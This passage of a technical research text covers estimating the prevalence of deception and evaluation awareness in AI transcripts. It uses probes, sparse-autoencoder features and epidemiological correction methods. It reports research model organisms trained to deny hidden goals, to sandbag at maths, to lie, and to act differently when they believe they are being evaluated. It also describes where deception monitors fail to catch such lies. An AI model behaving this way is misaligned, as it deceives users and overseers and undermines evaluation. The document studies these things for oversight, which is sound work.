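Even a successfully trained belief may not be active all the time. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. At a 2% false-positive rate, their probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers. When free users asked about the same goal, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged 2% of those denials.

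If the model's denials to free users were lies, the probe's sensitivity for those users was 2%, but the denials may have been honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users might not "believe" it has the goal. They argue similarly about a model trained to do badly at maths, for which their probe's AUROC was only 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the prompt included an example of the hidden behaviour, which supports the idea that the model had not been aware of that behaviour. The explanation is reasonable, but if researchers blame the label whenever the probe disagrees with it, no result can count against the probe.

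### Habits and confessions

A behavior that signals evaluation awareness can serve as a reference label for it. A researcher at UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, did this with a model that Tim Hua and colleagues had built from Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B. Hua's team had trained the model on documents stating that evaluators like Python code with type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of data a function handles, and that ordinary users prefer simpler code. If the model then writes more type hints, it is probably acting on a belief that it is being evaluated.

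The researcher gave the model coding problems along with a plain statement that it was either under evaluation or in real use.

| Model and instructions | Type hints when told of an evaluation | Type hints when told of real use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11–12% | 11–12% |
| Trained model, with reasoning | about 70% | 12% |
| Trained model, without reasoning | about 25% | about 11% |

When the model reasoned before answering, it explicitly mentioned the evaluation in essentially all of the extra responses with type hints. Without reasoning, it almost never mentioned the evaluation, but the share of responses with type hints was still 14 percentage points higher than in real use. The type hints therefore revealed some evaluation awareness that a reader of the text would have missed.

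Type hints are a better indicator for groups of responses than for single responses, because the model uses them in about one response in nine anyway. The 14-point excess is also not the share of responses in which the model was aware of the evaluation. If the model used type hints whenever it was aware, it was aware in about 16% of responses. If it used them only half the time when aware, the figure is about 36%. The prompts stated outright that this was an evaluation, so the model may have registered it every time and acted on it only sometimes. Other prompts with much the same meaning produced a far smaller effect.

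The same experiment tested the most convenient label, whether the model writes that it suspects a test. The researcher regenerated responses that mentioned the evaluation until the mention disappeared. About half of the new responses still had type hints, compared with a baseline of about 10%. Labeling by written reasoning would classify all of these responses as unaware, so if a probe correctly flagged them, the validation would record false alarms. Smith and colleagues make the general point that such labels can't distinguish a probe that detects deception from one that detects only deception the model puts into words.

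Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Cooney and colleagues questioned the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B about four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained into it. It reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, so self-report would have a false-positive rate of nearly 20% for this model on these questions. Two Qwen models reported having them on 0% to 2.5%.

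### What the published tests found

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) reported the best-known early result, a linear probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code. The probe judged a response by its average score over tokens, but the code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens. When they set the threshold using whole-response averages instead, sensitivity on a roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

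Natarajan and colleagues later tested the same kind of probe on more varied lies, using ten datasets and Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 when the prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK questions about known facts. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe more often scores the honest response higher than the dishonest one. The average across all ten datasets was 0.689.

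The problem was that what probes learned from one kind of lie didn't carry over well to others. The activations did contain the information, since probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%. An error rate therefore applies to one probe, built from one wording, and not to deception probes in general.

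They recommend choosing a probe to match the kind of deception one is worried about. Picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.797, though they chose the probes after seeing the results. This advice is more useful to a company watching for a specific threat than to an analyst estimating prevalence, who usually doesn't know which kinds of lie the transcripts contain.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports AUROCs for probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, along with sensitivities at a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the probe's estimated probability of deception. These are the results for a standard linear probe at the deeper of the two layers tested.

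| What the model lied about | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, after instructions to convince the user | 99% | 0.84 |
| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 76% | 0.31 |
| Its knowledge of the user's gender, after training to hide it | 10% | 0.56 |
| Its knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0% | 0.13 |

Sensitivity alone can be misleading here, but the AUROC limits what the error rates can be. Take one lie and one honest response at random. If the probe flags only the lie, it has ranked the pair correctly, and if it flags only the honest response, it has ranked the pair wrongly. It follows that

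sensitivity × (1 − false-positive rate) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − sensitivity) × false-positive rate

For the multiple-choice questions, a sensitivity of 76% and an AUROC of 0.31 are possible only if the probe also flagged at least 58% of the honest answers. Even in the top row, it must have flagged at least 14% of them. (Harm Pressure Choice, the test with the disputed answer key, supplied the multiple-choice questions, so bad labels may explain part of that row.)

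Zhang, Yan and colleagues obtained a much better AUROC of 0.979 for false reports by software agents. They had 37 transcripts with a false report and 295 without. The probe detected 7 of the 37 when the threshold was set to flag 1% of neutral turns. Raising this false-alarm rate to 2% tripled the sensitivity, to 21 of 37, and at 5% the probe detected all of them.

These figures also mix units, because the false-positive rate is per turn and the sensitivity is per transcript. If the AUROC also refers to whole transcripts, the upper limit above means the probe flagged fewer than 3% of the honest transcripts at the strictest setting and fewer than 5% at the middle one. The transcripts average 16 turns, so if false alarms occurred independently at the per-turn rates, the probe would have flagged about 15% and 28% of them. The false alarms must therefore be much rarer here than in the neutral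 turns, or concentrated in a few transcripts.

Lies that come from training have been harder to detect than prompted lies. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, then measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A value of 0.5 means the detector flags lies no more often than honest responses. For a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained. For another probe, which reads the activations after the model is asked whether it lied, the median fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

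The corresponding AUROCs fell less, to 0.75 for both probes. Lies on the trained models still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold was too high to catch many of them. An analyst who applied the sensitivity measured on requested lies to the trained models would badly underestimate how often they lied.

Newer probes do better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on FIBS and tested them on seven kinds of model organism from Cooney and colleagues and on the one that promotes a cloud provider. Their most flexible probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, which is good evidence that the earlier failures came partly from narrow training data. But we can't use this result to estimate sensitivity to natural lies, because the researchers kept only false denials that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had also flagged.

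### Blatant and faint cases

Diagnostic tests usually detect severe disease more easily than mild disease, so their measured sensitivity depends on the mix of patients in the validation set. Epidemiologists call this a spectrum effect. A test validated on hospital patients and then used on the general public will miss a larger share of cases than its published sensitivity implies.

In *Seroprevalence of anti-SARS-CoV-2 IgG antibodies in Juba, South Sudan* (2021), Wiens, Mawien and colleagues tested 2,214 residents for antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19, and 22.3% were positive. They had no blood samples from people in Juba with confirmed infections, so they had to estimate the test's sensitivity from patients in Boston. Because mild infections tend to leave fewer antibodies and Juba's population is young, they built a synthetic group of Boston patients in which 80% had had mild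 infections and 20% had been in hospital.

In that group, the test's sensitivity was 64.7%. After correcting for it and adjusting for age and sex, Wiens and colleagues estimated that 38.5% of the population had been infected. With the same blood samples from Juba, the estimate would have been 34.8% if 60% of the validation group had been mild cases, and 45.6% if all of them had been. The estimate therefore depends on how severe the undetected infections are assumed to have been.

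A probe's measured sensitivity depends on the mix of cases in the validation set. Suppose a probe catches 95% of blatant cases, in which the model dwells on the possibility that it is being tested, and 40% of cases in which the suspicion is faint. A validation set with nine blatant cases for every faint one gives a sensitivity of 89.5%. If only 20% of natural cases are blatant, the sensitivity on natural cases is 51%. The probe would then flag 510 of 1,000 natural cases, and an analyst who divided by 0.895 would estimate 570 cases instead of 1,000.

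Validation sets for probes tend to favour blatant cases because researchers can label those with confidence. For instance, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes could detect politically motivated falsehoods from Chinese models. A judge scored each answer's deceptiveness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only answers that scored above 90 or below 10. Their probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Filtering the answers this way is a sensible way to get clean labels, but a count of real answers would include the evasive and half-true ones in the middle, which are probably harder to classify.

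Nobody knows the natural mix of blatant and faint cases for most target states. An analyst can still measure the probe's sensitivity separately for each kind of case and recalculate the estimate under several plausible mixes, as the Juba survey did.

False-positive rates also depend on which negatives are tested, since some resemble the target state much more than others. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined detectors that read a model's activations to spot jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the model's safety training. A threshold set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless prompts flagged close to 5% of new prompts from the same collection, but a larger share of prompts from real users. The curated prompts tended to get lower scores, so the threshold was too low for real traffic. Thresholds set on one collection of real users' prompts transferred better to another, though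 not perfectly, and the size of the collection did not explain the difference.

A validation set for an evaluation-awareness probe should include exam questions, discussions of AI benchmarks and code with automated tests, in about the same proportions as in the transcripts to be counted, as well as text like recipes and holiday plans. Using only recipes and holiday plans would underestimate the false-positive rate.

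Wiens and colleagues could measure false positives directly. They tested 104 blood samples that other researchers had collected in Juba in 2015, before the virus existed, so any positive result had to be false. The background signal was higher than in samples from Boston, and they chose a threshold that none of the 104 exceeded. In the type-hint experiment, the original model provided a similar baseline, since it showed the habit 11–12% of the time without the special training. For most internal states, researchers have no group of known negatives.

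### Error rates of sparse features

Researchers usually choose a sparse feature because its name matches the target state and count the units on which it is active. They have to measure the feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate as they would for any other probe.

They also have to define "active". A sparse feature's value is exactly zero on most tokens, so a natural rule is to count any value above zero. A stricter rule is to count only values above some higher level, which excludes weak and possibly irrelevant activity. Suppose a feature exceeds zero in 80% of the transcripts in the state and 5% of the others, but exceeds the higher level in only 50% and 0.5%. In the running example, the looser rule would flag about 609 transcripts and the stricter one about 122. Error rates measured under one rule can't be used to correct a count made under the other.

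A feature's name is weak evidence of its sensitivity. Researchers name a feature based on its top examples, so they don't see texts that express the concept but leave the feature at zero. Suppose a feature is active in 30 of the 145 transcripts that are in the state in the running example, and in none of the others. Every top example would show a model that suspects a test, so the name "this is a test" would be accurate, but the feature's sensitivity would be 21%. Top examples aren't enough to determine the false-positive rate either, because a feature can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and a vague one when it is weakly active.

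Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to look for cases that a feature misses. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activate it and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active at all. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 50% or less, including 23 with 20% or less.

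To check whether the generated texts were poor examples of the feature, the researchers asked human judges to compare some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it. The judges rated 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for real activating texts. Chance also affects the scores, because there were only ten texts per feature. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would score 50% or less about 15% of the time.

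Most features did well, but this method tests whether a feature responds to texts like those that already activate it, and ten of the 15 examples were the strongest available. The figures may therefore have their own spectrum effect and overstate sensitivity to fainter expressions of the concept. Tian and colleagues also excluded rare features and those that needed a longer context, which removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. A feature that represents a model's suspicion that it is being tested could easily be excluded on both grounds.

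Larger dictionaries had lower sensitivity, averaging 92% to 94% with about 65,000 features and 85% to 87% with a million. One likely reason is that a larger dictionary can split a broad concept into several narrower features, each covering only part of it. Another likely reason is absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. Training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time, so a "maths" feature may stay at zero when an "algebra" feature is active. Similarly, a general feature for suspecting a test might stay at zero on coding benchmarks because the dictionary has a separate feature for those.

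An analyst could count a transcript as positive if any of several related features is active. This recovers some of the missed cases, but false alarms accumulate across features as they do across tokens, so the analyst needs to validate the group separately.

Researchers can also train a probe on the whole set of sparse features, using labelled examples to weight each one. Moustafa and colleagues expected this to isolate deception more cleanly than ordinary activations do, but the two performed similarly on Gemma 2 27B. Such a probe no longer depends on finding one feature with the right name, but it again needs reference labels, with all their weaknesses.

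## Correcting a count for false positives and misses

An analyst who has measured a probe's sensitivity and false-positive rate can use the share of transcripts it flags to estimate the share in the target state. The standard formula comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to judge how far to trust the result, because every input is itself an estimate.

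### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the formula from the earlier equation for apparent prevalence:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the true prevalence gives

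apparent prevalence = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true prevalence

The quantity in brackets is Youden's index, or J. If no transcript is in the state, the probe flags transcripts at its false-positive rate, and each percentage point of true prevalence adds J percentage points of flags. Subtracting the false-positive rate from both sides and dividing by J gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

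true prevalence = (apparent prevalence − false-positive rate) ÷ J

In the running example, J is 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69. The probe flags 2% of transcripts. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate leaves 1%, and dividing that by J gives 1.45%, or 145 transcripts in 10,000.

The divisor is 0.69 rather than the sensitivity of 0.70 because the subtraction removes slightly too much. It removes 100 flags, 1% of all 10,000 transcripts, but only the 9,855 transcripts outside the state can produce false alarms, and they produce about 98.6. Dividing by a slightly smaller number corrects for the difference.

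The formula fails if J is zero. The probe then flags cases and non-cases equally often, so the count is the same whatever the true prevalence. A J just above zero is nearly as bad, because the division magnifies every error in the numerator. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the median balanced accuracy of 0.52 that Cooney and colleagues found for one probe on models trained to lie corresponds to a J of 0.04. With that probe, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the apparent prevalence would become an error of 2.5 points in the estimate. (A negative J causes no mathematical problem, as Edwards and colleagues point out, since a detector that is reliably wrong is still informative.)

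The estimator also assumes transport, meaning the error rates measured on the validation set hold for the transcripts being counted. The share of cases can differ between the two. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, showed this for AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. In their simulation, the true share of correct answers was 50% in the test data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the validation data. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout because the judge's two error rates were the same in both datasets. An analyst can therefore validate a probe on a set where half the transcripts are cases, even if the state is rare in practice.

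However, error rates often differ between kinds of transcript. Suppose half of the 10,000 transcripts are chats and half are coding sessions, and the probe has a sensitivity of 70% on both but a false-positive rate of 0.5% on chats and 1.5% on coding sessions.

| | Flagged | Corrected with the group's own false-positive rate | Corrected with the average rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.0% | 0.72% | 0% |
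| Coding sessions | 3.0% | 2.19% | 2.90% |
| All transcripts | 2.0% | 1.45% | 1.45% |

Correcting with the average false-positive rate gives the right total but misleading figures for both groups, and would suggest that the state never occurs in chats. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend correcting each group with its own error rates when those rates differ.

### How far off a raw count is

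The same equation shows how much an uncorrected count misleads. Dividing the apparent prevalence by the true prevalence and subtracting one gives the relative bias:

relative bias = (sensitivity − 1) + false-positive rate × (1 − true prevalence) ÷ true prevalence

The first term is the effect of missed cases, and the second is the effect of false alarms. In the running example they are −0.30 and +0.68, so the raw count is 38% too high.

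The contribution from missed cases can't go below −1, which would mean that the probe caught nothing, but the contribution from false alarms has no such limit. The fraction at the end of the formula is the number of non-cases per case. When 1.45% of transcripts are in the state, there are 68 non-cases per case, and a false-positive rate of 1% produces 0.68 false alarms per case. If only one transcript in 1,000 is in the state, the same rate produces about ten false alarms per case, because there are 999 non-cases for each one, and the raw count is nearly 11 times the true number. Perfect sensitivity would make the overcount slightly worse, because misses partly offset false alarms.

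False alarms would stay below a tenth of the number of real cases only if the false-positive rate were under 0.15% in the running example, or under about 0.01% if one transcript in 1,000 were in the state. Few published probes have been tested on enough negatives to show that they meet the 0.01% limit.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. This judge's scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for models above it. The gap between two models' raw scores can therefore be smaller than the gap in their true accuracy.

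### Uncertainty from three estimates

Suppose the running example's error rates come from a validation set in which the probe flagged 140 of 200 cases and 5 of 500 non-cases. The corrected figure of 1.45% then depends on three samples: the 10,000 transcripts, the 200 cases and the 500 non-cases.

The corrected prevalence depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the sensitivity. If the true sensitivity were 60% instead of 70%, the corrected prevalence would be 1.69%. If the true false-positive rate were 1.5% instead of 1%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.73%, about half the original estimate.

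The delta method turns this into a standard error. It treats the formula as a straight line close to the estimated values, then adds up the variance that each estimate contributes. Write A for apparent prevalence, S for sensitivity, F for the false-positive rate and T for the corrected prevalence. With n transcripts in the count, m₁ cases and m₀ non-cases in the validation set, the result is

variance of T = [A(1 − A)/n + T² × S(1 − S)/m₁ + (1 − T)² × F(1 − F)/m₀] ÷ J²

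When the state is rare, the multiplier T² is tiny and the multiplier (1 − T)² is close to one, so errors in the sensitivity hardly matter and errors in the false-positive rate have almost their full effect. In the running example, the false-positive rate contributes 90% of the variance, the count 9% and the sensitivity 1%. The standard error is 0.67 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.1% to 2.8%.

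Ignoring the uncertainty in the error rates would give an interval from 1.05% to 1.85%. Running the probe on an unlimited number of transcripts would shrink the margin of error only from 1.31 percentage points to 1.25.

Edwards and colleagues work through a real case with the same problem. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The false-positive rate came from another study, in which the test wrongly flagged 1 of 32 people without HIV. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from estimating the false-positive rate on only 32 people.

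### Better intervals near zero

The validation data are compatible with none of the transcripts being in the state, even though the delta method's lower limit is 0.1%. With 5 false alarms among 500 non-cases, an exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The probe flagged 2% of transcripts, which falls within that interval, so every flag could be a false alarm. If the true false-positive rate were 2%, a sample of 500 non-cases would still produce five or fewer false alarms about 6.5% of the time.

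The delta method does not account for this because it assumes that errors follow a symmetric bell curve, which poorly describes a count as small as five. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with simulated surveys in which the true prevalence was 1.2% and the test had been checked on 371 negatives. When the true false-positive rate was 0.4% or 0.6%, the delta method's 95% intervals contained the true prevalence only about 89% of the time.

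Their own, slower method tests each possible prevalence and excludes it only if no plausible combination of error rates could have produced the data at that prevalence. In the same simulations, its intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, and each took about half a minute to compute.

An approximate interval by Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel is easier to calculate. It makes small adjustments to the data before applying the delta formula:

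- Add one flagged and one unflagged transcript to each validation group. In the running example, the false-positive rate becomes 6 in 502, or 1.20%, and the sensitivity becomes 141 in 202, or 69.8%.
- Add about two flagged and two unflagged transcripts to the main count (1.92 of each for a 95% interval). The apparent prevalence becomes 2.02%.
- Calculate T and its standard error from the adjusted figures. They are 1.20% and 0.73 points.
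- Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [T × S(1 − S)/m₁ − (1 − T) × F(1 − F)/m₀], which here is only −0.01 points.
- Go 1.96 standard errors either side, and cut off anything below 0% or above 100%.

The result is an interval from 0% to 2.6%. Lee and colleagues recommend this method for AI judges and tested it on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. They treated the votes as the truth and used 10% of them for validation. Over 100 random splits for each of six models, the intervals contained the model's true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time. But they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so an interval that accounts for a mediocre judge's errors may not be very useful.

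These formulas assume independent transcripts. If the transcripts come in groups, such as repeated runs of the same prompt template, a bootstrap is more suitable. It imitates the sampling process on a computer:

1. Draw whole groups from the original transcripts at random, with replacement, until there are as many groups as before. Calculate the share of transcripts flagged.
2. Do the same with the validation cases and the validation non-cases, and recalculate both error rates.
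3. Put the three new figures into the Rogan-Gladen formula.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Edwards and colleagues specify resampling the validation data as well as the main count, because resampling only the main count would leave out most of the uncertainty. Grouping can affect the margin of error as much as the false-positive rate does. If the running example's transcripts were 100 runs of each of 100 templates, with the correlation of 0.2 used earlier, the margin of error on the corrected prevalence would grow from 1.3 points to about 2.2.

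The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when false positives are very rare. If the probe flagged none of the 500 non-cases, every resample would also have a false-positive rate of zero, so the interval would include no uncertainty about that rate.

A Bayesian analysis avoids this. It starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each of the three unknowns (the true prevalence, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate) and updates them using the data. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version. If every false-positive rate is equally likely beforehand, after x false alarms in m₀ non-cases the rate follows a Beta(x + 1, m₀ − x + 1) distribution. In the running example this is Beta(6, 496). Even with no false alarms, the distribution would allow a rate above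 zero. The sensitivity is estimated the same way. A computer then finds which values of the true prevalence best explain the number of flags, considering only values between 0% and 100%.

| Method, for the running example | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Sampling error of the count only | 1.05% to 1.85% |
| Delta method | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| Lang-Reiczigel | 0% to 2.6% |
| Bootstrap, ungrouped transcripts | 0% to 2.7% |
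| Bayesian, all values equally likely beforehand | 0.2% to 2.4% |

The analysis hasn't ruled out a prevalence of zero, even though the Bayesian lower limit is 0.2%. The interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so it always excludes the lowest possible value. Here, zero is still more than a fifth as plausible as the most likely value. The result also depends on the prior. Treating every prevalence from 0% to 100% as equally likely assumes only a 1% chance, before seeing the data, that the prevalence is below 1%, which is a strange assumption about a rare state.

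Flor and colleagues compared several methods on about a million simulated data sets. Older intervals, including Rogan and Gladen's, contained the true prevalence much less often than they should have. The Lang-Reiczigel and Bayesian intervals performed as intended, and the Bayesian ones were very slightly shorter. But the simulated prevalences were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about one in 50 was below 2%. The simulations by Cai and colleagues are more relevant for rare states.

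### Estimates below zero

The Rogan-Gladen formula gives a negative answer when the apparent prevalence is lower than the estimated false-positive rate. If the probe in the running example had flagged 80 transcripts instead of 200, the corrected prevalence would be (0.8% − 1%) ÷ 0.69, or −0.29%. The formula gives an answer above 100% when the apparent prevalence is higher than the sensitivity.

Prevalence can't be negative, but the negative estimate is still informative. Apart from chance, a probe flags at least as many transcripts as its false-positive rate implies, so the true false-positive rate on these transcripts is probably below 1%. Five false positives in 500 would not be surprising if the true rate were 0.8%. The data are then consistent with a prevalence of zero, and the Lang-Reiczigel interval runs from 0% to about 0.8%.

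A count of only 10 flags would be harder to explain, because it would imply a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, well below the exact interval's lower bound of 0.3%. The likely explanation would be that the probe wrongly flags the validation negatives more often than ordinary transcripts. Edwards and colleagues write that, for tests in general, an impossible estimate may be a sign that the validation data don't apply to the population being studied.

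Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, which is harmless for a single figure but biases an average. Suppose a company surveys many models, none of which is ever in the state, and checks the probe on 500 fresh non-cases for each one. About half of the corrected estimates will be above zero and half below, so they will average roughly zero. If the company replaces the negative ones with zero, the average rises to about 0.26%. It is better to record every corrected estimate and its interval unchanged, and to replace negative estimates with zero only in the figures shown to readers.

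Bayesian estimates are never negative, but they still have this bias. If the true prevalence is zero, any estimate that has to be positive will be too high.

### The Santa Clara survey

The best-known dispute over these methods began in April 2020, when a Stanford-led team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for COVID-19 antibodies. Fifty people, or 1.5%, tested positive. The team weighted the sample to match the county's population and estimated in its first preprint that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a death rate among infected people of 0.12% to 0.2%. Estimates of that death rate from places with known outbreaks were between 0.5% and 1%.

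In *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, Gelman and Carpenter (2020) argue that the preprint didn't properly account for uncertainty in the false-positive rate. The test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 samples known to be negative, or 0.5%, but an exact 95% interval for that rate extends to about 1.8%. Only 1.5% of residents tested positive, so every positive result could have been false, as in the running example. Their Bayesian analysis of the unweighted data gave an interval for prevalence from 0% to 1.8%.

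The survey team then collected much more validation data. The revised 2020 preprint combined 13 sets of negative samples, with 16 false positives among 3,324 samples. It estimated prevalence at 1.2% before weighting (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% after weighting (interval 1.3% to 4.7%). The final paper, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, appeared in 2021.

Cai and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the survey, calculated how much the extra negatives helped. They used the same unweighted count, 50 positives in 3,330, both times.

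| Negative samples | False positives | Corrected prevalence | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | 3 | 0.85% | 0% to 2.06% |
| 3,324 | 16 | 1.24% | 0.68% to 1.87% |

The second interval clearly excludes zero, even though it uses the same residents' test results. But this holds only if we can treat the 13 sets of negatives as one large sample with a single false-positive rate. Gelman and Carpenter object that the rates varied between the sets by more than chance would explain. If the rate depends on the laboratory or the source of the blood, then 3,324 samples from 13 sources are weaker evidence of the false-positive rate in a new survey than 3,324 samples from that survey's own population would be.

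They dealt with this using a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own sensitivity and false-positive rate, drawn from a shared distribution. The model estimates from the data how much these rates vary between studies. An earlier blog post by Gelman, *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020), had widened the revised interval to between 0.3% and 2.4%, mostly by allowing for this variation.

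The full model's result depended heavily on the prior. With weak assumptions about how much the studies differ, the interval ran from 0% to 16%. The upper limit was far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because the sensitivity data came from just three studies, too few to show how much sensitivity varies. Under those weak assumptions, the test could have detected fewer than one case in ten. When Gelman and Carpenter assumed more modest variation, which they considered realistic, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%.

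Cai and colleagues argue that the test's false-positive rate may have been lower than measured. Some of the negative samples dated from the pandemic, and they think most of the few "false positives" came from people who had been infected. If so, those samples were mislabelled, and the corrected prevalence estimate was too low. The argument is plausible, but it replaces a measured error rate with a judgement about which errors were real.

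Gelman and Carpenter conclude that the data are consistent with the original claim of 50 to 85 times as many infections, but also with almost no infections. A probe validated on several collections of ordinary prompts can have the same problem. If its false-positive rate is 0.2% on one collection and 2% on another, pooling them gives an average with a narrow interval, but that interval doesn't account for how much the rate could differ on a new collection.

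The Santa Clara data also show why the delta method can fail when prevalence is near zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the prevalence had two peaks, one of them at zero. The delta method approximates the distribution only around the best estimate, so it can't detect a second peak elsewhere.

### How many negatives to label

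Since the false-positive rate dominates the uncertainty for rare states, an analyst can use it to plan a validation set. If the count itself is very large, the number of non-cases needed for a given margin of error is about

m₀ = [1.96 ÷ (margin × J)]² × F(1 − F)

For the running example's probe, this gives the following numbers.

| Margin of error on the corrected prevalence | Non-cases needed |
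|---|---|
| ±1 percentage point | 800 |
| ±0.5 points | 3,200 |
| ±0.25 points | 12,800 |
| ±0.1 points | 80,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many non-cases. If the goal is only to show that the prevalence is above zero, 1,000 non-cases with 10 false alarms would be just enough, because the upper limit on the false-positive rate would fall to 1.8%, below the 2% of transcripts flagged.

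A probe that raises no false alarms in validation still has an uncertain false-positive rate. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit is about 3 ÷ m₀, where m₀ is the number of non-cases tested, so zero false alarms in 500 non-cases are consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%. Brownstein and Chen list several antibody tests that had no false positives among 80 control samples, but the official 95% intervals for their false-positive rates extended to about 4.6%.

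All of these numbers depend on the non-cases being correctly labelled and independent. With the 0.74% label error estimated for FIBS, the probe's measured false-positive rate would be about 1.5% instead of 1%, and the corrected prevalence would fall from 1.45% to 0.7%. More labels of the same quality would narrow the uncertainty range around the estimate without correcting this error.

If labels are expensive, the analyst also has to decide how to divide them between cases and non-cases. Lee and colleagues found that when both error rates are low, the interval is shortest if

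m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ A − 1) × √(F ÷ (1 − S))

With the running example's figures, this comes to about nine non-cases for every case. Out of 700 labels, 630 should be non-cases and 70 cases, which would give a margin of error of 1.20 points, compared with 1.54 for an even split. (The probe's sensitivity of 70% is too low for the approximation to be exact. Minimising the delta-method variance directly gives a ratio of about 15 to 1, but the margin is almost the same.)

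The formula uses the error rates that the labels are meant to measure, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot of, say, ten labels of each kind. Ten non-cases are too few to estimate a false-positive rate of 1% well, but a rough guess is enough because the margin changes little over a wide range of ratios.

They also asked whether it is better to use human labels to check the judge, or to skip the judge and label a random sample of the responses. With the same number of human labels, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat direct labelling on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

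By the same comparison, labeling 700 randomly chosen transcripts would give an estimate of the running example's prevalence to within about 0.9 points, better than the 1.2 points from validating the probe. But researchers often can't label ordinary transcripts for an internal state. When they can, they can use other estimators that combine those labels with the probe's flags.

### When a detector flags nothing

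If a detector flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the true prevalence. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and the automated quality check meant to catch its mistakes. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the check flagged none. People who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects, which no correction to the count of zero could have recovered.

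The cause was the system's design. A language model graded each conversation and often detected the problems. In one set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the final check didn't use those grades or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The check's sensitivity and J were therefore both zero for most of the defects.

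The paper concludes that a rate of zero from an automated check can't limit the true rate without independent human data. That is right if the check's sensitivity is unknown, but a count of zero is informative when there is good evidence that the check would have caught the cases. If the running example's probe had flagged none of the 10,000 transcripts, and its sensitivity on them was 70%, the rule of three would limit the apparent prevalence to 0.03% and the true prevalence to about 0.04%.

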